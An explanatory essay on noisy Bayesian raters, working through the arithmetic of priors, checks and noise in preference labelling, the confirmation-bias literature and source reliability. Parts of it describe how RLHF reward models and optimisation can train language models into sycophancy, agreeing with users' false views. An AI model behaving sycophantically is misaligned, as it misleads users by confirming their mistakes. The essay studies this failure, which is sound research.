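# Noisy Bayesian raters: why a rational judge prefers answers that match prior belief, and what training on such judgments does

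## What a rater judges and how the judgment trains a model

Developers train conversational language models partly on human judgment. A person, called a *rater*, reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, and training then pushes the model towards answers like the ones raters chose. Raters often can't check the answers, so they rely on what they already believe, which gives an advantage to answers that fit those beliefs. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether judging this way is sound, mistaken or a sensible way to save effort. A *noisy Bayesian rater* is a simplified model of a judge who combines a prior belief with an imperfect check of the answer and then chooses with some randomness.

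Suppose a user asks a model whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker. One answer is that it does, because the razor stimulates the root. The other is that shaving doesn't change the hair, and the regrowth only feels coarse because the razor leaves a blunt end. The second answer is true, but the rater has heard since childhood that shaving thickens hair and would put the chance that it does at about 70%. They have a couple of minutes to judge and no way to look the matter up. Both answers are fluent and about equally long. The first is the *belief-consistent answer*, meaning that it agrees with what the rater already thinks.

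### Prior, evidence and log-odds

Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining an existing belief with new evidence. The rater's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before looking at the evidence in hand, here 0.7 for the claim that shaving thickens hair. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance. The rater's claim stands at 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. New evidence multiplies those odds:

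posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

The rater's evidence is the explanation about blunt ends. Suppose the rater thinks an explanation this convincing is twice as likely to turn up if shaving has no effect as if it thickens hair. The likelihood ratio for the claim is then 1/2, and the odds that the claim is true fall from 7:3 to 7:6, or from 70% to about 54%. The rater has moved a good way towards the correction but still finds the false answer slightly more likely to be right. If the rater had thought the explanation three times as likely, the odds would have fallen to 7:9, or 44%, and the rater would have switched. The rater switches when the likelihood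 ratio against the claim exceeds 7/3.

A second rater who gives the claim only 30% could find the explanation exactly as persuasive and end at odds of 3:14, or 18%. The two would then choose different answers even though they agree about the quality of the argument. Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. About 0.9% of Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year. In the encyclopedia's figures, learning that a person was 75 or older multiplies the odds of death by about ten, which raises the probability to only 8.2%.

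Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of a claim is the logarithm of its odds. With natural logarithms, the rater's prior contributes +0.85 and the explanation −0.69, for a total of +0.15. According to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the mathematics, this scale makes it easier to grasp how strong a piece of evidence is. Alan Turing used the same method in wartime codebreaking, as his assistant, the statistician I. J. Good, recalled in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Turing added up logarithms of likelihood ratios, unaware that the philosopher Charles Peirce had called this quantity "weight of evidence" in 1878. He measured it in decibans, tenths of a unit on the base-10 logarithmic scale, and Good thought that one deciban or half of one was about the smallest change human intuition can perceive. The rater's prior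 comes to +3.7 decibans and the explanation to −3.0, which leaves 0.7. On Good's estimate, the rater would barely notice that difference, and a little randomness could easily reverse the choice.

### What people call confirmation bias

A psychologist might call the rater's choice of the false answer confirmation bias, but that term covers several different things. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) traces it to an experiment Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to discover a rule governing triplets of numbers by proposing triplets, and some mainly proposed ones that fit the rule they already had in mind. People can search this way without wanting their rule to be true. Later researchers extended the term to the ways expectations influence what people look for, remember and accept.

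Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, pick out five forms with wide experimental support:

- *Biased evaluation*: judging information that opposes one's view more critically than information that supports it.
- *Biased assimilation*: letting opposing sources change one's belief less than confirming sources do.
- *Attitude polarisation*: people with extreme views on both sides becoming more extreme after seeing the same evidence.
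- *Belief perseverance*: reluctance to change a belief in the face of contrary evidence.
- *Selection of sources*: preferring sources that confirm what one already believes.

Several of these can occur together, which is partly why people confuse them. Pilgrim and colleagues imagine Alice, who has no view on vaccine safety until her neighbour Bob starts telling her every week that vaccines are dangerous. She becomes a little wary, begins to think Bob is reliable because what he says matches her slight belief, and ends up sure both that vaccines are dangerous and that Bob is reliable. When she then hears on the news that vaccines are safe, she discounts the report (evaluation), changes her belief only a little (assimilation), and stays convinced that vaccines are dangerous (perseverance).

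The rater's case is narrower. The two answers arrive together, so the rater does not choose the sources. The label records the rater's verdict on the answers, not their state of mind afterwards, so only evaluation enters training directly. Assimilation, polarisation and perseverance affect training indirectly, by shaping the beliefs that the rater brings to the next comparison. The rater's evaluation also differs from *motivated reasoning*, which is judging a claim by whether one wants it to be true. Few people care what the truth about shaving is, and the rater's arithmetic would be the same for a claim they found unwelcome.

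### Two senses of "bias"

Whether the rater is biased depends on what "biased" means. In the looser sense, a bias is a tendency in one direction. The rater has one, because given two answers of equal quality, they will usually pick the one that matches their beliefs. In the stricter sense, a bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correct judgment, and researchers who study belief usually use a Bayesian standard. A rater can have the tendency without departing from that standard.

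Hahn and Harris show why through signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence. In that theory, an unbiased decision-maker always picks the hypothesis under which the evidence is more probable. This policy gives the most correct decisions only when the two hypotheses are equally common. If cancer is rare, a doctor who reads mammograms this way will send many healthy patients for further tests. When base rates are unequal and both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate policy is to favour the more common hypothesis by an amount that the base rates determine.

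Statisticians have a similar result for estimates. An estimator is biased if its average differs from the true value. Its expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so a biased estimator that varies less can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Hahn and Harris compare two ways of estimating a proportion from a small sample. The one that starts from a uniform prior is biased, but it is more accurate on average over all possible proportions.

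An unbiased rater, in the signal-detection sense, would choose the correction in the shaving example, since the explanation favours it two to one. By the rater's own probabilities, that choice has a 54% chance of being wrong. The analogy with the mammogram is weak in one respect, because a hospital can count how often cancer occurs, while the rater's 70% is a belief. Relying on that belief improves accuracy only to the extent that about 70% of the claims raters hold with 70% confidence are true, and the shaving claim is false.

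Philosophers face the same difficulty in defining bias. In his 2022 book *Bias*, Thomas Kelly defines it as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He distinguishes a pejorative sense, as with a partial judge, from an innocuous one, as with a loaded coin. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that misleading evidence produces false beliefs without bias. For example, people who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were fitting their beliefs to what they could see. Kelly seems to count such people as biased because they violate a norm of truth, whereas the reviewer thinks the relevant norm is to fit belief to evidence.

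Our rater is in the same position as those people. They are wrong about hair, as others who grew up with the same story will be, but they may have done nothing wrong given the evidence they have met. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing a non-pejorative sense of "bias". If he is right, calling the rater biased is a criticism, and the critic needs to say which norm the rater broke.

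Whether a judge counts as biased also depends on which Bayesian model is the norm. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in the simplest model, which has a single hypothesis, evidence from every source counts equally, so judging unwelcome evidence more harshly departs from the model by definition. In a model where the judge is also unsure how reliable the source is, the same harshness can be rational. They therefore avoid calling any behaviour biased outright and say which model it departs from.

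### From preference labels to a trained model

The rater's choice enters training as a *preference label*, which records only that the rater preferred one answer to another. It leaves out the reason for the choice and how sure the rater was, so a rater who is 54% sure and one who is 99% sure can produce the same label. Any information about strength of preference has to come from how often raters choose each way over many comparisons.

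Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' labels to train a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses it in two stages. In the first, developers fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, so that the differences between scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. They usually use the Bradley–Terry rule, which converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has read.

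In the second stage, policy optimisation, developers change the language model so that its answers score higher. The *base policy* is the model's distribution over possible answers before this stage. Training raises the average score, while a penalty keeps the model close to the base policy. The *optimisation pressure*, written β, is how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged, draw N answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score. A larger N then means more pressure, since the best of a hundred answers usually scores higher than the best of two.

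No step in this sequence checks whether shaving thickens hair. If enough raters prefer the first answer, the reward model will tend to score answers of that kind higher, and optimisation will make them more common. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with tasks where a program can verify the result, such as by running unit tests or checking a mathematical proof. If the reward favours wrong answers on those tasks, the verifier is faulty, but in preference-based training such a reward can accurately reflect what raters like.

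### The rater's belief and the user's belief

Developers worry most here about *sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a user's stated or implied view when that view is false. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the average probability, over prompts that convey a false view, that the model's answer agrees with that view. A prompt may state the view, as when someone writes that they believe climate change is a hoax, or imply it, as when they ask why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. Some researchers also use the word for flattery, or for a reluctance to push back even where nobody has made a factual error. Under the narrower definition, a model that gives the wrong answer to a neutral question about shaving is mistaken but not sycophantic, because the prompt contains no view for it to endorse.

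A rater who prefers the belief-consistent answer is therefore teaching the model to agree with the rater's own belief, which is not yet sycophancy. Suppose the user had instead written that their beard has thickened since they started shaving, and asked why. An answer that accepts this agrees with both the user and a rater who believes that shaving thickens hair. That rater might choose it out of *self-agreement*, because it matches their own belief. A rater who knows that shaving doesn't thicken hair might also choose it, because it seems kinder or more supportive. The two labels are identical, but better information would change the first rater's choice and might not change the second's.

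If the user correctly writes that shaving makes no difference, a rater who holds the popular view will tend to favour the answer that contradicts the user, so self-agreement produces a label against agreeing with the user. Self-agreement rewards agreement with users only to the extent that raters and users share their mistakes, which common misconceptions make likely. Shapira and colleagues expect the overlap to be greatest under author-coupled labelling, where the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that this produces more sycophantic models than labelling by independent raters.

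Training a model on such labels raises two separate questions. The first is whether a rater who cannot check the answers reasons well in preferring the one that fits their belief. The second is whether reward modelling and optimisation preserve the strength of that preference, amplify it, or remove it. The questions are separate because a rater can reason correctly from a false prior and still supply a label that teaches the model something false.

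## The case that trusting your own belief makes ratings more accurate

The simplest defence of the rater is that, over many comparisons, someone who uses their prior beliefs picks the true answer more often than someone who ignores them. The noisy Bayesian model lets us calculate this difference in accuracy.

### A belief, a check and a choice

A rater holds a prior p that a claim is true and must choose between two answers, one asserting the claim and the other denying it. Before choosing, the rater checks which answer is right, for example by working through the explanation or trying to recall a relevant fact. This check points to the correct answer with probability q, whether the claim is true or false. At q = 0.5 the check is no better than a coin toss, and at q = 1 it is always right.

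For the shaving claim, p is still 0.7 and q is 0.65. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so this check is slightly weaker evidence than the explanation about blunt ends, which the rater thought twice as likely if shaving has no effect as if it does.

If the check comes out for the claim, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability (the probability after the evidence) of

(0.7 × 0.65) / (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35) = 0.455 / 0.56 = 0.8125

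If the check comes out against the claim, the posterior is

(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65) = 0.245 / 0.44 ≈ 0.557

A rater who wants to be right as often as possible picks the answer with the higher posterior. That is the belief-consistent answer whether the check is favorable or adverse, because an adverse check makes the rater much less sure of the claim but still leaves its probability above 50%.

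In log-odds, the prior contributes ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the claim, and an adverse check subtracts ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, which leaves 0.23. The rater should overrule the belief only when the check's log-odds exceed the prior's. If the check is equally reliable on true and false claims, this requires q to be greater than p. With a 65% check, a rater who gives the claim more than 65% should always pick the answer that asserts it, and a rater who gives it less than 35% should always pick the denial. A rater between those two figures should follow the check.

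*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) derives these thresholds for someone who must guess which of two known biases a coin has after tossing it once. It also covers checks that are better at recognising true claims than false ones, which can reverse the result. Suppose a check passes 90% of true claims but also 60% of false ones, perhaps because fluent false answers look fine on a quick reading. On an equal mix of true and false claims it is right 65% of the time, like the first check. But a false claim now fails four times as often as a true one, which is more than the 7/3 ratio needed to overturn the rater's prior. This rater should follow the check, and will be right 75% of the time. A check's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether a rater should have changed their mind.

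### One thousand claims

Suppose a rater meets 1,000 claims, gives each of them a 70% chance, and 700 turn out to be true. With the original 65% check, the results fall out like this:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Check comes out for the claim | 455 | 105 |
| Check comes out against the claim | 245 | 195 |

A rater who always chooses the answer that matches their belief gets 700 claims right, while one who always follows the check gets 455 + 195 = 650 right. They differ only on the 440 claims where the check contradicts the belief, and on those the belief is right 245 times and the check 195 times. No policy that uses only this belief and this check can beat 700, because the belief is right more often than not whether or not the check agrees with it.

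The rater who goes with the belief makes errors only on the 300 false claims but gets all of them wrong, including the 195 where the check correctly came out against the claim. A rater who followed the check would get only 105 of the 300 wrong. The shaving claim is one of the false claims.

At these values, following the belief is five percentage points more accurate than following the check, the difference between p and q, and the advantage grows with stronger beliefs. Raters do better still if they follow the belief only when it is more reliable than the check. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between 50% and certainty, and each belief is as reliable as its holder thinks. Always following the check is then right 65% of the time, and always following the belief is right 75% of the time. Following the belief only when it is above 65%, and the check otherwise, is right about 77% of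 the time.

### Adding noise to the choice

No rater is perfectly consistent. A simple model assumes that the rater chooses each answer with that answer's posterior probability, so someone who is 55.7% sure of a claim picks the answer asserting it 55.7% of the time. This matches the Bradley–Terry rule, with the posterior log-odds as the difference in scores.

When the claim is false, the check comes out for it 35% of the time and against it 65% of the time. The probability that the rater picks the false answer is therefore

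0.35 × 0.8125 + 0.65 × 0.557 = 0.284 + 0.362 = 0.646

So the noisy rater prefers the false answer in 64.6% of comparisons where the belief is false. When the claim is true, the two weights swap, and the rater picks the true answer 72.3% of the time. Putting the two together gives the last line of this comparison:

| How the rater chooses | Right overall | Picks the false answer when the claim is false |
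|---|---|---|
| Always the more probable answer | 70% | 100% |
| Always as the check comes out | 65% | 35% |
| In proportion to the posterior | 61.2% | 64.6% |

Noise makes the rater less accurate overall than either of the consistent policies. When the belief is false, however, the noisy rater does better than the consistent believer, because some of the checks that contradict the belief now affect the label. Reducing the noise raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy when the belief is false. A steadier rater who chose according to the square of the posterior odds would be right 66% of the time overall, but would pick the false answer in 73% of the cases where the belief is false. Developers usually want careful, consistent raters, but these raters produce worse labels than noisy ones on the claims where raters are mistaken.

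### Why leaving the prior out would be a mistake

Someone might reply that a rater should judge the answers on their merits and keep their own opinion out of it. Hahn and Harris give the strongest argument against this, again from signal detection theory. The judge chooses a hypothesis once the evidence for it passes a threshold called the criterion. Call the two hypotheses H1 and H2. The criterion that gives the best results on average is to choose H1 when

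P(evidence | H1) / P(evidence | H2) > [P(H2) / P(H1)] × [stake if H2 is true / stake if H1 is true]

Each stake is the gain from choosing correctly plus the loss from choosing wrongly. The formula printed in their chapter inverts the ratio of prior probabilities. This looks like a slip, since a rare disease would then take less evidence to diagnose than a common one, contrary to their mammogram example. If H1 is that the shaving claim is false, and the stakes are equal, the criterion is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, but the check supplies a likelihood ratio of only 1.86.

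An "unbiased" rater would use a criterion of 1 and switch to the denial whenever a check went against the claim. Hahn and Harris write that when base rates or stakes are unequal, "it would be irrational to adopt an unbiased decision criterion". They allow that people's actual criteria may differ from the best one, which would be a fault. But experimenters rarely find out what base rates and stakes their participants had in mind, and without those they can't tell what the best criterion is.

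Psychologists call leaving out the prior *base-rate neglect*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1973. In Hahn and Harris's example, someone who neglects the base rate takes a positive test for a rare illness such as AIDS as near proof of it. When the prior is high, neglect instead leaves people less sure than they should be. A rater who gives shaving a prior of 70% and then reports only what the check showed makes this second mistake.

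Earlier experiments, in which people guessed which of two bags a handful of coloured chips came from, support the same conclusion. Participants gave both the prior and the chips less weight than Bayes' rule requires. A rater who underweighted both in the same proportion would be less sure of their choice but would not change it, since 0.85 still exceeds 0.62 after both have shrunk. The rater would be biased towards their belief only if they underweighted the evidence more than the prior.

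The Slate Star Codex post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives a more everyday example. A friend in Berkeley reports seeing a coyote, and the blogger believes her because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If the same friend reports a polar bear, the blogger assumes she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Suppose, for illustration, that such a report is a thousand times more likely if the animal was there than if it wasn't. If the prior odds of a coyote are 1 to 10, the report raises them to 100 to 1. If the prior odds of a polar bear are 1 to 10 million, the same report raises them only to 1 to 10,000. The listener gives both reports the same weight as evidence and is still right to doubt the polar bear.

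The blogger concludes that someone who rejects evidence for vaccine safety is attempting ordinary reasoning but doing it badly, with a very strong prior on something false and too little weight on new evidence. One reader objected that this explains only a fraction of confirmation bias, because a person should still shift a little each time they see new evidence. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to labels than to people. A rater whose check contradicts their belief does shift, from 70% to 55.7%, but a consistent rater gives the same label as if they had not shifted.

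These claims are about how a judge ought to reason, and raters might reason much less well. In *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*, Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom distinguish using Bayesian inference to prescribe how people should evaluate hypotheses from using it to describe where their behaviour agrees with it and where it departs. A single false label can't show a departure. Hahn and Harris ask critics to show that a judge goes wrong on average, over a broad range of cases, and does some harm as a result. The shaving label is one of the 300 errors that even the most accurate policy makes.

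### When the belief is less reliable than it feels

The 700 correct answers depend on the prior being *calibrated*, or right as often as the rater expects. If only 60% of the claims the rater believes with 70% confidence are true, following the belief gets 60% right, while following the check still gets 65%. The rater can't detect this from their own calculation, because it assumes the 70% is right. With a 65% check, five points of overconfidence are enough to remove the advantage of following the belief.

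Overconfidence of that size is quite possible. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) note that people seem on the whole able to monitor the contents of their memories, but are often overconfident about whether what they know is correct. The case for trusting belief is therefore weakest for moderate beliefs, where the margin over the check is small. A person who is 95% sure and right 85% of the time is badly overconfident, but would still do better to trust the belief than a check that is right 65% of the time.

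Even a well-calibrated rater's beliefs can be unreliable on the claims they are asked to judge, because developers don't draw comparisons at random from everything the rater believes. Prompts written to expose a model's errors may be full of popular misconceptions. If half of the claims that raters believe with 70% confidence in such prompts are false, following those beliefs will be right only half the time. But if most pairs of conflicting answers arise because a model occasionally gets common knowledge wrong, the beliefs will be right more than 70% of the time. A developer could find out which is happening by mixing in questions with known answers, asking raters how sure they are, and checking how often they are right at each level of confidence.

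### When the aim is not to be right most often

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally. Suppose instead that rewarding the claim when it is false is worse than rejecting it when it is true. Once it is about 26% worse, a 65% check that comes out against the claim is enough to justify choosing the denial. Once it is more than 4.3 times as bad, the rater should choose the denial even when the check supports the claim. Nobody is likely to care that much about a mistake over shaving. But if the claim were that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, a rater with the same 70% belief might be right to prefer the warning every time.

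Whether a rater should use their prior also depends on the instructions. If the developer asks which answer is more likely to be correct, the rater should base the label on the posterior. If the developer asks which answer makes the better case, the rater should ignore the prior and choose the blunt-ends explanation if they find it more convincing, even if they doubt its conclusion. If the developer asks only which answer is "better", the rater has to decide which of these questions to answer.

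A developer may also care more about what they can learn from a label than about its accuracy. The most accurate rater picks the same answer whether or not shaving thickens hair, so the developer learns no more from the label than from asking people what they believe. A rater who follows the check picks the answer asserting the claim 65% of the time if the claim is true and 35% if it is false. The noisy rater picks it 72.3% and 64.6% of the time, which makes the two cases much harder to tell apart.

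The check still has value if the rater reports a probability instead of a choice. Hahn and Harris cite a result from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1974), in which a forecaster who gives something probability x receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if it turns out true and x² if it turns out false. Forecasters whose probabilities break the laws of probability receive a larger penalty than they need to. Under the same rule, a rater who ignores the check and always reports 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who ignores the prior and reports 65% or 35% averages 0.2275. A rater who reports the posterior, 81.25% or 55.7%, has the lowest average of the three, 0.194. Recording the 55.7% would preserve the evidence from the check, but a preference label would not.

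### When another check is cheap

If a rater has a 70% belief in a claim and only has to pick an answer, one check that is right 65% of the time doesn't help, because neither result can change the choice. Two such checks can change it. If both come out against the claim, the log-odds fall to 0.85 − 1.24 = −0.39, and the rater should switch. A rater who follows this rule is right 74.1% of the time, and picks the false answer in 57.8% of the cases where the claim is false, down from 100% with one check or none. With four checks, switching when at least three are adverse, the rater is right 78% of the time and picks the false answer in about 44% of those cases.

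These figures assume that the checks are independent, and reading the same explanation twice does not give two independent checks. Looking the claim up would help more, since a source that is right 95% of the time would outweigh a 70% belief on its own. A rater with a search engine and a spare minute therefore has little reason to go with the belief. The argument for trusting it applies to raters who have no better check available, or none worth the time.

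Stronger beliefs need more checks to move them. If each check is right 65% of the time, a rater who starts at 90% needs four more adverse results than favourable ones before switching. Brody and colleagues illustrate this with a "tenacious Bayesian" who gives one of five possibilities 90% and the others 2.5% each. When noisy evidence favours one of the others, this person's view hardly changes for a long time, even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly. Brody and colleagues add that abandoning a strong belief means becoming more uncertain for a while, which they regard as generally contrary to rational thinking. This is less convincing, because the strength of the prior is enough to explain the tenacity, and Bayes' rule can require a rater to become more uncertain. For example, one adverse check takes a rater from 70% to 55.7%.

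Their main result is a separate argument that people who can choose their evidence do best by choosing sources close to what they already believe. The argument relies on a formalism borrowed from quantum probability and assumes that the sources are honest, if noisy. It has little bearing here because the rater doesn't choose which answers to judge.

### Counting the belief once

The noisy Bayesian rater treats a check as 65% reliable whichever way it comes out. The rater's belief enters the calculation once, as the prior, and doesn't affect how much weight the check gets. By contrast, many people whom psychologists accuse of confirmation bias seem to trust evidence less because it disagrees with them.

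Baker (2022), in *Mathematical models of confirmation bias*, argues that discounting data is not irrational in itself, because results are often less precise than reported. It becomes a problem when the discount depends on the direction of the result. In one of her simulations, a person thinks a patient's blood pressure is about 120, then sees readings that average 140, with a standard deviation of 10, and treats higher readings as less trustworthy. By Baker's formula, with the mild discount she uses, their estimate settles about 2 points below the true average, and further readings don't close the gap. They also become more confident than their estimate deserves. The influence of an ordinary prior would have faded as the readings accumulated.

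The argument from accuracy therefore supports starting from a prior belief, but not also discounting an answer's evidence because it contradicts that belief. The discount needs another justification. One possibility is that the disagreement is itself a reason to doubt the answerer, since Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the same argument is weaker evidence when it comes from a less reliable source.

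## The case that agreement is evidence of a reliable source

A rater usually doesn't know how reliable the writer of an answer is, and has to judge that partly from what the answer claims. You will trust a stranger's fourth claim more if you know the first three are true, and less if you think one of them is false. The same reasoning applies more weakly when a rater thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. The claim is more likely right than wrong, so a person who asserts it is slightly more likely to be reliable.

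Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, argued that scientists can rationally treat agreement with their beliefs as evidence that a source is reliable. In his studies, scientists rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their own beliefs. He proposed a Bayesian model in which the reader considers the reliability of the source as well as the hypothesis. The model assumes that good sources are right more often than poor ones, and that the reader thinks the hypothesis more likely true than false. The reader then expects most correct reports to support the hypothesis. Since good sources are correct more often, a supporting report is more likely to have come from a good source than a contradicting one is. A reader who follows Bayes' rule should therefore think less of a study that contradicts their belief, even if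 they can't find a flaw in it. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe a general consensus that biased evaluation can be rational in this way.

### A report with two causes

Pilgrim and colleagues follow Koehler in treating a report as depending on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. They draw this as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each arrow marks a direct influence. One arrow runs to the report from the claim and another from the source's reliability. No arrow joins the claim and the reliability, because the facts about hair don't affect who is a careful writer.

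In their example, the judge gives the claim 80% and thinks the source equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source reports the truth 75% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the judge should expect these numbers:

| | Cases | Report supports the claim | Report denies the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 400 | 300 | 100 |
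| Claim true, source unreliable | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 575 | 425 |

If the report supports the claim, the probability that the source is reliable rises from 50% to 325/575, or about 57%. If the report denies the claim, the probability falls to 175/425, or about 41%. Bayes' rule alone therefore leads the judge to think better of a source that agrees with them.

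The same report also changes the judge's belief in the claim. A supporting report raises it from 80% to 87%, and a denial lowers it to 71%. The denial has to lower it for the reasoning to be legitimate. Before hearing the report, the judge expects support 57.5% of the time and a denial 42.5% of the time, and the average of 87% and 71%, weighted by those chances, is 80%. A judge whose belief rose after support but did not change after a denial could expect, before hearing any evidence, to become more confident. Jern and colleagues describe an extreme case that no Bayesian model can justify, in which a gambler becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green.

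### What the lower trust can be used for

The previous section left open whether a judge may give an answer's evidence less weight because it contradicts their belief. In this network, the judge may trust the source less after such a report, but should not also discount the report itself. The two reports in the example shift the log-odds of the claim by the same amount, 0.51, in opposite directions. The size of the shift depends on how often the judge expected the source to be right before the report, which was 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, derive the general result for a similar network: the likelihood ratio for the claim depends on the judge's initial trust in the source but not on their initial belief in the claim.

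The 65% check in the shaving example could come from a source of this kind, because by the same figures a source with a 60% chance of being reliable is right 65% of the time. If it contradicts a rater who gives the claim 70%, the rater's belief falls to 55.7%, as before, and their trust in the source falls from 60% to about 55%. If the rater then started again from 70% and used the lower trust to weigh the same report, they would end at about 57%, having counted their prior belief twice.

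The judge should apply the lower trust to whatever the source reports next. Suppose the source in the example then supports a second, unrelated claim to which the judge gives even odds. The judge's belief in that claim rises to about 64% if the source agreed with them on the first claim and to about 60% if it didn't, so one surprising report makes only a small difference.

If the source keeps contradicting the judge on the same claim, the effect on trust eventually reverses:

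| Denials heard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | 80% | 71% | 61% | 51% | 41% |
| Trust in the source | 50% | 41% | 39% | 44% | 52% |

Trust recovers because an unreliable source, answering by coin toss, is unlikely to give the same answer four times in a row. By the fourth denial, the judge has changed their mind about the claim and trusts the source slightly more than at the start. The calculation treats each denial as an independent attempt at the question, so someone who repeats one opinion four times has supplied only one report.

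The judge must also remember that their beliefs about the source and the claim depend on each other. If the judge looks the claim up after a single denial, their trust in the source should rise to 60% if the claim was false and fall to 33% if it was true. A judge who stored only "41% reliable" and "71% likely" could not make that correction, and people with limited memories may often forget how the two beliefs are linked.

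### Whether people revise their trust this way

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people, recruited largely through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, to rate the reliability of six sources from 0 to 10. The participants then imagined each source making a claim and rated its reliability again. One source, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist for some participants and a drug addict for others. He claimed either that plenty to drink was one of the best remedies for a severe cough or that valium was. Expected claims raised the reliability ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12.

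Both changes are in the direction the network implies. In the example above, trust also falls more after a surprise (9 points) than it rises after agreement (7 points). But the result for unexpected claims didn't clearly replicate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, expected claims raised ratings by 0.51 points and unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2. The 95% interval for that drop ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so the researchers couldn't tell whether unexpected claims had any effect.

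The second sample may have found the claims less surprising. In companion experiments with similar participants, the Swedish group initially rated the convincingness of unexpected claims at 2.96 out of 10 on average, and the Mechanical Turk group rated it at 4.31. If we treat these ratings loosely as probabilities, the network implies that trust should fall from 50% to 44% in the Swedish group but only to 48% in the Mechanical Turk group.

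Asking about reliability might prompt people to think about it, so a further experiment with 416 people left the question out. Participants read that a source had made an expected or unexpected claim, then rated a second claim they were unlikely to have an opinion about, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. A comparison group who read only the second claim rated it just 0.09 points lower than the expected-claim group did. The results suggest that an implausible claim lowers trust in a source more than a plausible one raises it, although the difference between the comparison group and the unexpected-claim group did not meet the researchers' criterion for a clear effect.

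These experiments support the direction of Koehler's argument, but they can't show whether people revise their trust by the right amount, because participants gave ratings on a ten-point scale and nobody knows what probabilities those ratings stood for.

### Sources that are wrong more often than right

Collins and colleagues also tested how a source affects belief in its claims, and one result complicates the rule that a contradicting report must lower belief. Reliable sources made their claims more convincing, by 1.84 points in the Swedish group and 2.23 on Mechanical Turk, while unreliable sources made theirs less convincing, by 0.72 and 1.73 points.

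In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one tosses a coin, so its reports should have no effect on what you believe. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, which Collins and colleagues call "anti-reliable". For example, if a known liar tells you that your destination is to the left, you should turn right.

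A judge who distrusts a source enough can rationally become surer of a belief when the source contradicts it. Suppose the judge thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, thinks an unreliable source is right only 25% of the time, and sees a 30% chance that this source is reliable. The judge then expects the source to be right 40% of the time. If the source denies the claim, the judge's belief rises to about 86%, and if it supports the claim, the belief falls to about 73%. Opposite reports still move the belief in opposite directions, as Bayes' rule requires.

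This reasoning needs some prior evidence, beyond the disagreement itself, that the source is worse than chance. Collins and colleagues warn that people who treat their political opponents as anti-reliable will take whatever those opponents claim as evidence against the claim, which would speed up polarisation. Their own result is weaker evidence of such thinking than it looks, because they asked how convincing each claim was. Participants could have rated a claim less convincing because it came from a poor speaker, without thinking it any less likely to be true.

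### When two rational judges move apart

Two judges who follow Bayes' rule can see the same evidence and disagree more than they did before. Jern and colleagues give the example of two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows that the patient has high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more certain of their own diagnosis. This can be rational if the meaning of the cholesterol result also depends on the patient's blood sugar, and the doctors expect different blood sugar levels.

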